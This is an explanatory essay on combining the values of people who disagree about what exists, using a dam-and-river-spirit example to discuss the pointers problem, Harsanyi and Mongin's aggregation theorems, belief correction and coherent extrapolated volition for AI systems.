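# Combining the values of people who disagree about what exists

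## Values about things other people do not believe in

People value many things that other people do not believe exist. Some want their ancestors' ghosts to be at peace, or the essence of their nation to survive, and some think criminals deserve punishment because they chose freely. Others do not believe in ghosts, national essences or free choices of that sort. Theories of how to combine several people's preferences into one decision usually start from a list of possible outcomes that everyone ranks. People who disagree about what exists may not share such a list, because "the spirit is content" describes a possible outcome only to those who believe in spirits. Politicians and judges have long faced this difficulty, and the designers of AI systems that serve many people now face it too.

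In a small example, Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose between a dam at a pool in their river, a dam upstream and no dam. The pool is the better site. Ana believes that a spirit lives in the pool, that a dam there would ruin its home, and that a dam upstream would harm it slightly. Ben and Chloe believe there is no spirit. Each person scores the three options from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| | Dam at the pool | Dam upstream | No dam |
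|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Ben | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Chloe | 100 | 70 | 0 |

If Ana did not believe in the spirit, she would score the options exactly as Ben does: 100, 80, 0. The whole difference between their rows therefore comes from that one belief. Because of it, Ana puts the pool last, while Ben and Chloe put it first. Her 10-point gap between no dam and the upstream dam is how bad she considers the harm to the spirit, minus how much she values the dam. The scores compare options only within a row, so this gap need not equal a 10-point gap in Ben's row.

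Ana is invented, but people like her are common. Conrad Hackett, a demographer at the American research organisation Pew Research Center, told Hatfield (2026), in *Q&A*, that about three in four people worldwide identify with a religion. That figure counts identities and gives little information about beliefs. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) classes anyone who identifies as Christian as a Christian, whatever that person believes, and people who name no religion as unaffiliated, even if they attend worship. The disagreement also looks unlikely to fade. Diamant (2026), in *The Future of the Religiously Unaffiliated Population Around the World*, projects that the share of people with no religion will fall in the coming decades if recent trends continue.

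Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) reports a survey of beliefs that is closer to the dam example. It covered more than 50,000 adults in 36 countries. In the median country, 56% said that parts of nature such as rivers, mountains or trees can have spirits or spiritual energies. The median counts small and large countries alike, so this is not a share of the world's people, and "can have spirits" is a looser claim than Ana's belief in one particular spirit. Country figures in *God, spirits and the natural world*, a chapter of the same study, range from 87% in Ghana to 28% in Israel. The figure is 48% in the United States, so adults there are split almost evenly on the kind of belief that divides Ana and Ben. It is 56% in Japan, although more than half of Japanese adults have no religious affiliation.

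### What a world model contains

A world model is the picture of what exists and how it behaves that a person or machine uses to predict and choose. Ana's includes the river, the pool, her neighbours and the spirit. The set of things and properties in a world model is its ontology, and Ana's ontology has at least one item that Ben's lacks.

Observables are things that people can all detect whatever their world models, such as rainfall, the height of the water, or the sound of Ana saying that the spirit is angry. A latent variable, or hidden variable, is something that a world model posits but no one observes directly. The spirit's mood is a latent variable in Ana's model. Many things that nobody disputes are also latent variables. When Ben sees Chloe smile and infers that she is pleased, her pleasure is a latent variable in his model. Even a tree is partly latent, because the eye receives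 light and the viewer infers the solid trunk and the living wood inside it.

So it is not odd that Ana's model posits hidden things. Ben and Chloe dispute whether her latent variable for the spirit has a referent, meaning a thing in the world that it stands for. They agree that "tree" has referents and that Ana uses the word "spirit" sincerely, but they deny that the pool contains anything the word refers to.

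### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nearly all human values are about things that may be defined only inside a person's own model of the world. He considered an idealised person who reasons perfectly from a model of causes and effects. The model's variables are X, and u(X) is a number for how good the person considers each state of the world. The person picks the action a with the highest E[u(X) | a], the average value of u expected after a, weighted by how probable the model makes each state. Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning the person does not observe them directly, so the inputs to u may not be defined outside the model.

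People also care about the real state of these variables rather than their own estimates of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as high as one without it. When the pictures do include mass graves, the person ranks the world low, so the AI concludes that people prefer genocides that don't appear in the news. In a later review of his own essay, Wentworth gave a gentler example, in which someone pays to have their name etched on a plaque that will leave the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician leaves the name off, the customer did not get what they wanted, even if they never find out.

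These two points work together well enough for genocides and plaques, but not for ghosts. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to hear a comforting false report that they are. Wentworth asks: "What, then, should the AI do if there are no ghosts?" An AI that adopts the person's world model takes on its errors and will predict badly. An AI that keeps its own, better model may find nothing in it that the person's values apply to. Ana's values put an AI in the same position. If it is as sure as Ben that there is no spirit in the pool, it can forecast the water level very well, but its model has no spirit to apply her values to.

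Wentworth argues that skipping the hidden variables and asking people to rank actions would work for a reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power who knew where each of the AI's actions fitted into that model. Real people cannot foresee most effects of a large action, their models may be wrong, and some actions have no place in their models, as genetic engineering would have had none in a premodern thinker's. Ana's row in the table is a ranking of actions, so if her belief in the spirit is an error, that error affects her ranking. People's behavior is no more reliable a guide to their values, because their choices depend on their estimates and only on things they can affect. Ana's vote on this dam, for example, does not show how much she cares about spirits in rivers she will never see.

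The general problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another world model corresponds to a given latent variable, and to say what "corresponds" means. Wentworth calls it the pointers problem because, from the inside, a latent variable feels like a pointer to a real object. He thinks it doesn't always have a solution, since "ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably point to nothing. He thinks "tree" does point to something, because trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one gives information about the others. Even an alien with a very different world model would therefore have reason to pick the pattern out. This gives a rough test of whether a latent variable has a referent, which is whether it helps a stranger to predict. Ana could answer that the test favours things strangers find useful, and that a spirit might be real without being useful to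 a hydrologist.

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, considers the objection that the ghost case is easy because, if there are no ghosts, no ghosts are unhappy and the AI can turn to the person's other concerns. In response, Demski changes the example so that you and nearly everyone you know act to keep your ancestors' ghosts happy, and this is your reason for being honest, working hard and not killing your relatives. If there are no ghosts, you lose your reason for all of these things. Even so, Demski points out, there is no deep difficulty if your beliefs already settle how you would change your mind on learning that there are no ghosts, because an AI could work that out and act on it. The case is hard if you would not know what to think and would not trust your first reaction.

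The dam example is mild by this standard, because it stipulates that Ana would want what Ben wants if she did not hold her belief. A real Ana might not be able to say what she would want without that belief. Even if she could, she might object to anyone acting on her answer, because it describes what she would want if she were wrong, and she does not think she is wrong.

Another objection, and the main complaint of one reviewer of Wentworth's essay, is that the essay uses a fixed world model, while real people start with many possible pictures of the world and shift between them as evidence comes in. The reviewer proposed defining a person's values over a loose outline of the world and requiring each detailed picture to come with a map back to the outline, so that the values stay defined whichever picture proves true. For Ana, this would require a map from Ben's picture of the river to hers,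 with a rule for which states of a spiritless pool count as the spirit being content, and she and Ben could not agree on that to begin with. The reviewer also thought the essay's problem important but not very new, since de Blanc had described a similar "ontological crisis," in which a single agent replaces its own world model and must work out what its old goals now mean.

Wentworth's problem involves one person and one machine. The dam example adds people whose models conflict. Even if the AI's model were perfectly linked to Ana's, the AI would still need a way to weigh her values against those of two people who think some of her values are about something that doesn't exist.

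### Three kinds of mismatch

World models can fail to match in different ways, and some are much easier to deal with than others.

In the simplest case, two people share a variable and disagree about its state. For example, two believers in souls may agree that a person's soul outlives the body but disagree about whether it is reborn in another. Each can understand the other's claim and say what would follow if it were true, so their dispute has the same form as one over whether it will rain, though it is far harder to settle. Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about the afterlife* reports that in Sri Lanka 70% of Buddhists, 47% of Christians and 17% of Muslims believe in reincarnation. However, using the same word is weak evidence that people share a variable. In India, 48% of adults said that they believed in reincarnation, but only 43% said that there was definitely or probably life after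 death, which the interviewers left undefined, so some Indians evidently do not count rebirth as life after death.

Sometimes one person's single variable corresponds to several variables in another person's model. For example, one person may treat free will as a single thing that an offender either had or lacked, and believe that whether he deserves punishment depends on it. Another person's model may have three variables instead: whether the offender acted on his own reasons, whether anyone forced him, and whether he could have done otherwise with exactly the same past. If he acted on his own reasons and nobody forced him, but he could not have done otherwise, then "did he have free will?" has one answer in the first model and no single answer in the second.

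Demski describes the same structure with depression. People talk about it as one condition, but many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that strengthen one another. If five symptoms tend to occur together, a model without a hidden variable needs ten links, one between each pair. A model that adds one hidden cause, "depression", needs only five, one from the cause to each symptom. The second model is easier to store and quicker to use, which is a practical reason to posit the cause. But anyone who takes the hidden cause to be real accepts an additional fact about the world, one that could in principle differ while all five symptoms stayed the same.

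Demski then asks how an AI that tracked all the symptoms but had no variable for depression could help people who want to be rid of it. It could go wrong by trying to convince them that the depression was gone, or by falling back on their cruder model. He suggests that people should have reason, from their own point of view, to believe that the AI's estimates follow the true state of the thing they care about, perhaps better than their own estimates do, as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's view of the patient's illness. This is plausible for depression but harder to apply to the river. Ana might well trust an elder to know the spirit's state better than she does, but she has little reason to trust a machine in the same way when its model contains no spirits.

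The hardest mismatch arises when a variable in one person's model has no counterpart in another's. Suppose that someone believes in a national essence, an inner character that a people keeps through every change of language, law and population, and wants above all to preserve it. Someone else's model of the same country contains the language, laws, customs and families, but nothing that stays the same while they change. One way to distinguish this from a split variable is to ask the believer whether preserving everything on the other person's list would preserve the essence. If so, the list is a translation. If the believer says the essence could still be lost, the other model has no counterpart for it.

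Ana's spirit has no counterpart in Ben's and Chloe's models. Ben might treat it as a split variable and say that Ana really cares about the beauty of the pool, her grandmother's stories and the custom of leaving gifts there. Ana would reply that all of these could continue while the spirit was miserable. People may therefore disagree about which kind of mismatch they have, and classifying it means taking a side in that disagreement.

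People's models of the world differ even on where the boundary between nature and spirit lies. Pew Research Center asked people to choose between "the natural world is all there is" and the view that there is something spiritual beyond it. In the Philippines, 59% chose the natural world, but 73% said that parts of nature can have spiritual energies, so at least 32% must have given both answers (73 + 59 − 100). The wording may have confused some of them, but others may count spirits as part of nature. For them, a model that sorts everything into the natural and the supernatural would put the boundary in the wrong place.

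### What to combine, and whether to translate it first

An AI that advises on the dam could combine the three rows of scores as they stand. It could instead combine the wants behind the scores, such as the benefits of a dam or the welfare of a spirit, and assign a probability that the object of each want exists, but it would then have to choose whose probability to use. Or it could combine the scores that each person would give if they had true beliefs, provided it trusted itself to know which beliefs are true.

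It also has to specify whether these things must first be put into one shared picture of the world. Rows of scores seem not to need this, because all three people can see whether someone builds a dam. Wants do seem to need it, because Ben and Chloe have no variable for the welfare of a spirit.

The main proposals differ on both points. Some theorists would correct everyone's beliefs and combine the values that remain, and others would restate all the values in variables that everyone accepts. A third group holds that ordinary language already gives people enough common ground. The rest leave the spirit out of the calculation and either put each person's scores for the options on one scale or let the three bargain or vote. Economists and philosophers have also proved that when people differ in both beliefs and values, no method can meet all of a small set of conditions that each look reasonable,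 which limits what any of these proposals can achieve.

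## What the theorems prove when people disagree about the world

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group meeting a few reasonable-looking conditions must rank its options by adding up its members' values. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe the conditions. Each member has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and prefers the option with the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average of those numbers). The group chooses in the same way, with a utility function of its own. The group also obeys a form of the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. Harsanyi's form concerns ties: when every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that

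u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where u₀ is the group's utility, u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities, each w is a weight and c is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

If two options give every member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility for an option therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities for it. If a coin toss decides between two options, each member's expected utility for the toss is the average of their expected utilities for the two options, and the same is true of the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, possibly plus a constant, preserves these averages. The theorem does not fix the weights, and they mean little until some further rule makes the members' utility scales comparable.

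Harsanyi's options are lotteries with stated odds that everyone accepts, so members may want different things but cannot disagree about how likely anything is. Gilboa and colleagues think this is too restrictive, because much public disagreement is about how to reach goals that everyone shares, such as peace and prosperity. To drop the assumption, they use a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It starts with a list of possible states of the world, such as rain and no rain. An act gives an outcome for each state, and each person has a utility function u over outcomes and their own probabilities p over states. The value of an act a to a person is p(s₁)u(a(s₁)) + p(s₂)u(a(s₂)) and so on through all the states.

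### A bet that both sides want

Suppose that Ana also believes that a ritual at the pool brings rain. After the ritual she puts the probability of rain the next day at 0.9, and Ben puts it at 0.1. They bet 10 on whether it will rain, and each values money in proportion to its amount. Ana expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Ben, who gives a dry day a probability of 0.9, also expects to gain 8. Both prefer betting to not betting, so by the Pareto principle the group should prefer it too. But the bet only moves 10 from one of them to the other. If a neighbour charged each of them 1 to hold the stakes, each would still expect to gain 7, although together they would be certain to end up 2 poorer.

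In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls agreement spuriously unanimous when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. Half of them expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life and welcome that. The other half treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both think so, but their chances cannot both be that high.

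Mongin argues that such agreement gives an impartial observer no reason to share the preference, because the observer's reasons have to come from the individuals' reasons, and these conflict. Nor do the conflicting reasons require the observer to oppose the bridge. He also shows that such cases are common. In Savage's framework, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some two outcomes in opposite ways, they agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of acts. People can also agree spuriously on a voting rule. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, imagine supporters and opponents of an amendment who all welcome a two-thirds rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view.

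### Why someone's weight falls to zero

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that Harsanyi's result no longer holds when people's probabilities differ. Mongin's theorem, as he summarises it, assumes that the group and its members obey Savage's axioms and that the group respects unanimous preferences. If the Pareto principle covers only cases where everyone strictly prefers one option, the group must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities, which Mongin calls a form of dictatorship. Under a stronger Pareto principle, one person's strict preference also decides the matter when nobody else objects, and no group ranking can satisfy both this principle and Savage's axioms.

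A prize that matters to only one person shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose Ana wants a new coat and nobody else cares whether she gets one. One ticket wins her the coat if it rains after the ritual, and another wins it with a known chance of 80%. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 90%, so she prefers the rain ticket. The others don't mind, so the group must rate the rain ticket at least as highly as the other. The same reasoning applies to every known chance below 90%, and the reverse applies to every chance above it. If Ana's coat counts for anything, the group's probability of rain must therefore be 90%. But the same comparison with a coat for Ben gives 10%. The group cannot hold both probabilities, so it must give no weight to at least one of the coats. If it gives no weight to Ben's, it is indifferent between all the tickets for his coat, and his beliefs no longer constrain its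 probability of rain.

If Chloe agrees with Ben about the rain, the group can ignore Ana, or it can ignore Ben and Chloe. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice. Gilboa and colleagues worry that a ruling party might use the impossibility result as an excuse to ignore minorities, and they reply that the result rests on a version of the Pareto principle that people have good reason to reject.

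The theorems are about rankings of every conceivable act, including bets on coats. The three dam options cause no such clash by themselves, because Ana disagrees with Ben and Chloe about every pair, so there is no unanimous preference to respect. An AI that made only this decision could ignore the theorems, but one that advised the same people on many matters, including wagers and insurance, would have to take them into account.

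### People who are unsure

Few people hold a probability as exact as 0.9, so Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, gave each person a range of probabilities. A person firmly prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the range. In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under a climate policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. A European body that respects every firm preference the two governments share must use probabilities between 40% and 50%. In general, if each person has some private concern like Ana's coat, the group's range must lie inside the overlap of the ranges of everyone with positive weight. If the ranges of all the members have no overlap, someone must have zero weight. If anyone with positive weight holds one exact probability,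 the whole group must use that probability.

Nakamura (2026) proved in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that overlap is not enough if plausibility comes in degrees. In Nakamura's model, each person assigns a number c(p) to every probability distribution p. This number is 0 for the distributions the person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The person rates f at least as good as g if E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p, where E_p is the average under p. So when c(p) is large, the person can rate f at least as good as g even if g does much better under p.

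Nakamura proved that if the group respects unanimity, its own function c₀ satisfies c₀(p) ≥ wᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every distribution p. The group must find at least one distribution most plausible, so c₀(p) = 0 for some p. At that p, wᵢcᵢ(p) ≤ 0 for every person. Neither factor can be negative, so one of them must be 0, which means that either p is among the person's most plausible distributions or the person's weight is zero. So if no single distribution is most plausible to everyone, the group ignores someone.

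For example, suppose Ana and Ben both find any chance of rain between 0.4 and 0.6 fairly plausible, but Ana's best guess is 0.52 and Ben's is 0.50. If only the ranges matter, both can be included, but if best guesses matter too, one must be left out. Even people with the same world model rarely make exactly the same best guess, so very few groups could include everyone if best guesses mattered.

Doubt can also cause new conflicts. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) require that a group not call X at least as good as Y if none of its members would. In their example, two politicians both put the chance of state A between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give one of them 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and the other the reverse, while the status quo gives both 0. For each of them, some probability in that range gives the reform a positive expected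 value (30 × 0.8 − 70 × 0.2 = 10), so neither will call the status quo at least as good. But the reform gives them an average of −20 in both states, so a group that weighed them equally would be sure that the status quo was better. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group following this requirement can give weight only to one person or to several people who share a single exact probability, and that sharing a range of probabilities is not enough.

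### Weaker versions of the Pareto principle

According to Mongin, most writers respond to the impossibility by keeping the group's consistency and giving up the Pareto principle. Several have tried to keep part of that principle by excluding cases like the bet.

Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only to acts whose odds everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the group of Ana and Ben gives rain a probability of 0.5. At that probability the bet is worth nothing to either of them, so the neighbour's fee makes it a loss. Danan and colleagues instead apply the principle when everyone has the same tastes over the outcomes involved. The group's probabilities must then be averages of ones its members find plausible, so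 the European body could use any probability from 10% to 60%.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count unanimity only if some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. No shared belief supports Ana and Ben's bet, because if both gave rain a probability p, Ana would expect 20p − 10 and Ben 10 − 20p, and these cannot both be positive. They argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes cannot be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests somebody has made a mistake. Danan and colleagues describe a stricter test, proposed by Gayer and others in 2014, which requires each person's preference to hold under everyone else's beliefs too. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, count unanimity only under beliefs that society considers reasonable. When people disagree about whether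 spirits exist, that leaves open who decides which beliefs are reasonable.

Mongin does not think that excluding conflicting reasons is enough. He imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew black. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, which makes the total two, an even number. The observer should therefore reject a judgment that both people share and have reached sensibly.

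The objection disappears if the two people tell each other their answers, because each can then work out what the other drew. An AI that questions people separately is in the observer's position. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian Social Aggregation with Almost-Objective Uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to the principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which can force a group to accept agreement that exists only because people have different private information.

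Mongin also disagrees with the no-betting argument about tastes. In a second version of the bridge example, everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some people want only the first result, others want only the second, and each side thinks its gain is worth the cost. He regards their agreement to build the bridge as spurious too, though nobody disagrees about the facts. His standard would also deny any weight to many ordinary compromises, in which people accept the same plan for different reasons.

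### Putting the spirit into the list of states

These theorems are about uncertain events such as rain, warming and duels. This report extends them below to disputes over what exists, which is an inference from the theorems and not a result stated in the original papers.

Each state can specify every variable that appears in anyone's world model. For the river, a state specifies the rainfall, the water level, whether a spirit lives in the pool and, if so, its mood. Ana gives her probability to states with a spirit, while Ben and Chloe give theirs to states without one. Denying an entity therefore means giving probability zero to every state that contains it. Nobody has to translate the spirit into other terms, although Ben has to understand Ana's description well enough to deny it.

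If Ana is certain that there is a spirit and Ben is certain that there is not, no probability distribution is plausible to both, however vague they are about everything else. This is the worst case for the theorems, which then require that someone's weight be zero. The weaker Pareto principles avoid that result but give odd or uninformative advice. If the group averages the beliefs of Ana, Ben and Chloe with equal weights, it gives the spirit a probability of one-third, which none of them accepts and which would rise if another believer moved to the valley. The common-taste principle allows any probability from 0 to 1. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza 2025) describes a cautious criterion that Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed in 2014. It ranks one policy above another only if the first is better under every belief between those that people hold. If all three would care about the spirit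 if it existed, this criterion cannot rank the dam at the pool against no dam, because the dam is better if there is certainly no spirit and worse if there certainly is one.

The tests for spurious unanimity also yield different results here. Suppose Ana and an angler who does not believe in spirits both oppose the dam at the pool, Ana for the spirit's sake and the angler for the fish. The angler would still oppose the dam if there were a spirit, so both would oppose it if they shared Ana's belief, and their agreement passes the no-betting test. It fails the stricter test because Ana would want the dam if she shared the angler's beliefs.

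Doubt about the spirit could make agreement easier. The table gives one possible set of utilities for Ana, measured from no dam.

| | Dam at the pool | Dam upstream | No dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a spirit | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| If there is no spirit | 100 | 80 | 0 |

The table assumes Ana thinks the dam at the pool would be as bad if the spirit is real as it would be good if it is not. Her original row does not settle this, because it gives only the scores of someone who believes in the spirit. If she gives the spirit a probability q, the dam at the pool is worth 100 − 200q to her and the dam upstream 80 − 90q. She then prefers the upstream dam whenever q is between about 0.18 and 0.89. If Ben would care about a real spirit as she does, and gave it a probability of 0.2, he would score the pool at 60 and upstream at 62, so he would also choose the upstream dam. If Ana's range of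 probabilities for the spirit began at 0.1 and Ben's ended at 0.2, the group could count both of them under Danan and colleagues' result, using a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. Under Nakamura's stricter condition, the group would still count only one of them unless their best guesses matched.

The choice of states also determines whether Ana and Ben count as disagreeing about facts or tastes. If the list contains only observables, both predict the same walls and water levels after each choice, and Ana simply dislikes dams at the pool. They then share their probabilities about the dam, and Harsanyi's theorem applies, with the original rows as utilities. The conflict returns only where Ana's belief changes what she expects to observe, as with the ritual and the rain. This approach avoids the conflict over the dam, but it treats a preference that depends on a disputed claim as a matter of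 taste. Mongin reports a related criticism of economists who accept the Pareto principle once uncertainty about outcomes is resolved. The critics say no outcome is ever final, because each has further uncertain consequences. By that argument, "a dam stands at the pool" is not a final outcome for Ana.

### When utility depends on the state

In Savage's framework, any outcome can occur in any state and has the same utility in each. This works well enough for an outcome like having a coat, but "the spirit is content" cannot occur in a state without spirits. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory* (1998) examines what follows if utility can vary with the state.

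Some of the consequences follow from simple algebra. A group can give each act the score

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s) uᵢ(a(s), s)

which is each person's own expected utility, multiplied by that person's weight and added up. If every person's expected utility rises, so does V, so this ranking respects every unanimous preference whatever people believe, and everyone can have a positive weight. However, the group then has no definite belief of its own. For each state and outcome it has a single number, which could be the product of a high probability and a low utility or the reverse. Nothing in its ranking shows how likely it thinks the spirit is. It also approves Ana and Ben's bet, with a score of 16 if both weights are 1.

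If the group must also value a coat for Ana equally in every state, as she does, the argument about the tickets applies again and the group must adopt her probabilities. Schervish and Kadane (1991) found that a compromise between two people can satisfy both the Pareto principle and expected utility theory only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities may depend on the state. Danan and colleagues also cite a 2014 proposal by Billot and Vergopoulos that avoids the impossibility by enlarging the list of states.

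### Which premise to give up

When people's beliefs differ, therefore, no group ranking can use a single set of probabilities and also respect every preference they share and give each of them some weight. Each of the main proposals for an AI gives up some part of this set-up.

Correcting everyone's beliefs before combining their values means not taking their probabilities as given, so the group need not follow an agreement that depends on a mistake. Translating values into shared variables removes the disputed states, so the group no longer has to respect each value in the form its holder has it. Defenders of ordinary language question the assumption that people's values are numbers attached to the states of a world model. Adding up people's scores for actions keeps the full Pareto principle, even for bets, but drops the requirement that the group have its own beliefs. Bargaining and voting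 also do without a group utility function.

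## Correct everyone's beliefs, then combine

The impossibility theorems apply when people assign different probabilities. If everyone held the same true beliefs, Harsanyi's original theorem would apply again, and the options would be ways the world could really turn out. Several economists, philosophers and AI researchers have therefore proposed that a group should count the preferences its members would have if they were not mistaken. The group's shared picture of the world would then come from whoever has the facts right.

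### True, informed and laundered preferences

Harsanyi held this view. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he distinguished people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought that a group should add up only the true preferences. He also accepted a principle of preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for them. He saw no conflict between the two, because the correction relies on the person's own deeper wants.

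Harsanyi gave a medical example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). Medicine A is the best treatment for Ron's pneumonia, but he wrongly believes that B is best, so he asks for B. His informed preference is for A. Harsanyi favored following the informed preference because some actual preferences may be badly mistaken, and so run against the person's own interests.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test, cognitive psychotherapy, for whether a desire is rational. The person who has the desire repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant available information, without moral pressure from anyone else. The desire is rational if it survives this. The test doesn't depend on what the desire is for, so a strange desire can pass and an ordinary one can fail.

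Harsanyi did exclude some wants from the total, namely sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when the person holding them is fully informed. Goodin, in *Laundering preferences* (2010, first published in 1986), explains why a theory that counts wants might need such a step. If only satisfaction counts, feeding a starving person is no different from indulging that person's sadism. Laundering in this sense removes wants because they are bad, whereas the correction in Ron's case only replaces a false belief. Ana's wish to protect the spirit contains no malice, so only the correction of beliefs affects her.

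### The dam after correction

Suppose an AI is right that no spirit lives in the pool. Ana's corrected scores are the ones she would give if she didn't believe in the spirit: 100, 80 and 0. Ben's and Chloe's stay the same. The totals are 300 for the dam at the pool, 230 for the upstream dam and 0 for no dam. The original totals were 200, 240 and 100, so the correction changes the winner. The dam at the pool has the highest score in all three corrected rows, so it wins however the AI weights the three people.

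If there is a spirit, the AI must correct Ben's and Chloe's beliefs instead. Suppose Ben would then care about the spirit as Ana does, while Chloe would not care at all. Ben's row becomes 0, 90, 100 and the totals become 100, 250 and 200, so the upstream dam wins.

The calculation is this easy because the example gives Ana's corrected row. Whether an AI could work it out itself depends on why she wants to protect the pool.

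She may want her neighbours to be safe and think that an angry spirit sends floods. Like Ron, she is wrong about how to achieve her aim. An AI can remove the false belief, keep the aim and estimate the flood risk of each dam. Ben's and Chloe's models already contain everything she cares about here.

But she may want the spirit to be content for its own sake, as a parent wants a child to be content. Correct information about the river then gives her no better way of getting what she wants. Her concern might lapse, which would make her row 100, 80, 0. It might instead pass to the pool, where her grandmother left gifts, and her row might become 0, 100, 70. In that case the totals are 200, 250 and 70, and the upstream dam wins. Under Harsanyi's definition, the AI should use whichever preference she would form, but the definition doesn't explain how to find out which that is. Brandt's test would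 at least produce an answer, since the AI could predict what remained of her concern after the therapy. What usually remains is a psychological question that the idea of a true belief doesn't answer.

The real Ana would also lose peace of mind if the dam were built, because she would still believe in the spirit. Harsanyi thought the weight of pleasures based on incorrect information should depend on the person's own informed preferences, which he presumed would give them less weight than other pleasures. So Ana's comfort in believing that the spirit is content should probably count for something, but the totals of 300, 230 and 0 leave it out.

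### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied this kind of correction to all of humanity while looking for a goal to give a superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred would be disappointed on opening A and would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

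Only some of these reasons apply to Ana. Fred will open the box, but Ana will never see evidence that the pool is empty, so she will never regret protecting it. The case for correcting her depends on what she really wanted and what she would have chosen if she had known. Both are uncertain for someone who cares about the spirit's own good.

Coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. The AI acts on these wishes where they agree. In a restatement also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) contrasts this approach, in which a machine works out what goals people would want on reflection, with programming a particular moral theory into it.

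Yudkowsky expects knowledge to bring people closer together, because some disagreements come from different guesses about simple facts. But he does not assume it always will, and he names some ways extrapolation can go wrong. Spread occurs when the AI cannot predict a single result. Muddle occurs when a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance the person would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

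Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and there is no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something, and distance weakens wishes to make something happen faster than wishes to prevent it.

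These rules weaken the case for the dam at the pool, despite its 300 points. Ben's wish for the dam is his actual decision, so it has no distance. Ana would need a great deal of persuading, so her corrected wish for it is at a medium distance at best and should carry less force. The AI might then decline to build there. In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky took these rules out of the AI's starting design because they could make a poor design too hard to replace, and left them as rules that humanity might choose later.

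The spread among extrapolations also matters. If Ana's row comes out as 100, 80, 0 in some extrapolations and 0, 100, 70 in others, the AI should leave the options open and wait for her to decide. Waiting means no dam for now, which suits Ana because it keeps the pool as it is, but is the worst result for Ben and Chloe.

### What Yudkowsky expects of believers

One of Yudkowsky's examples is close to Ana's case. Fred hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. He also wants to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really because he hates him. The AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. It therefore leaves the killing out of his volition. Fred's wish survives the loss of the belief that came with it, but the wish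 is about Fred, who exists either way, whereas Ana's care has no object if there is no spirit.

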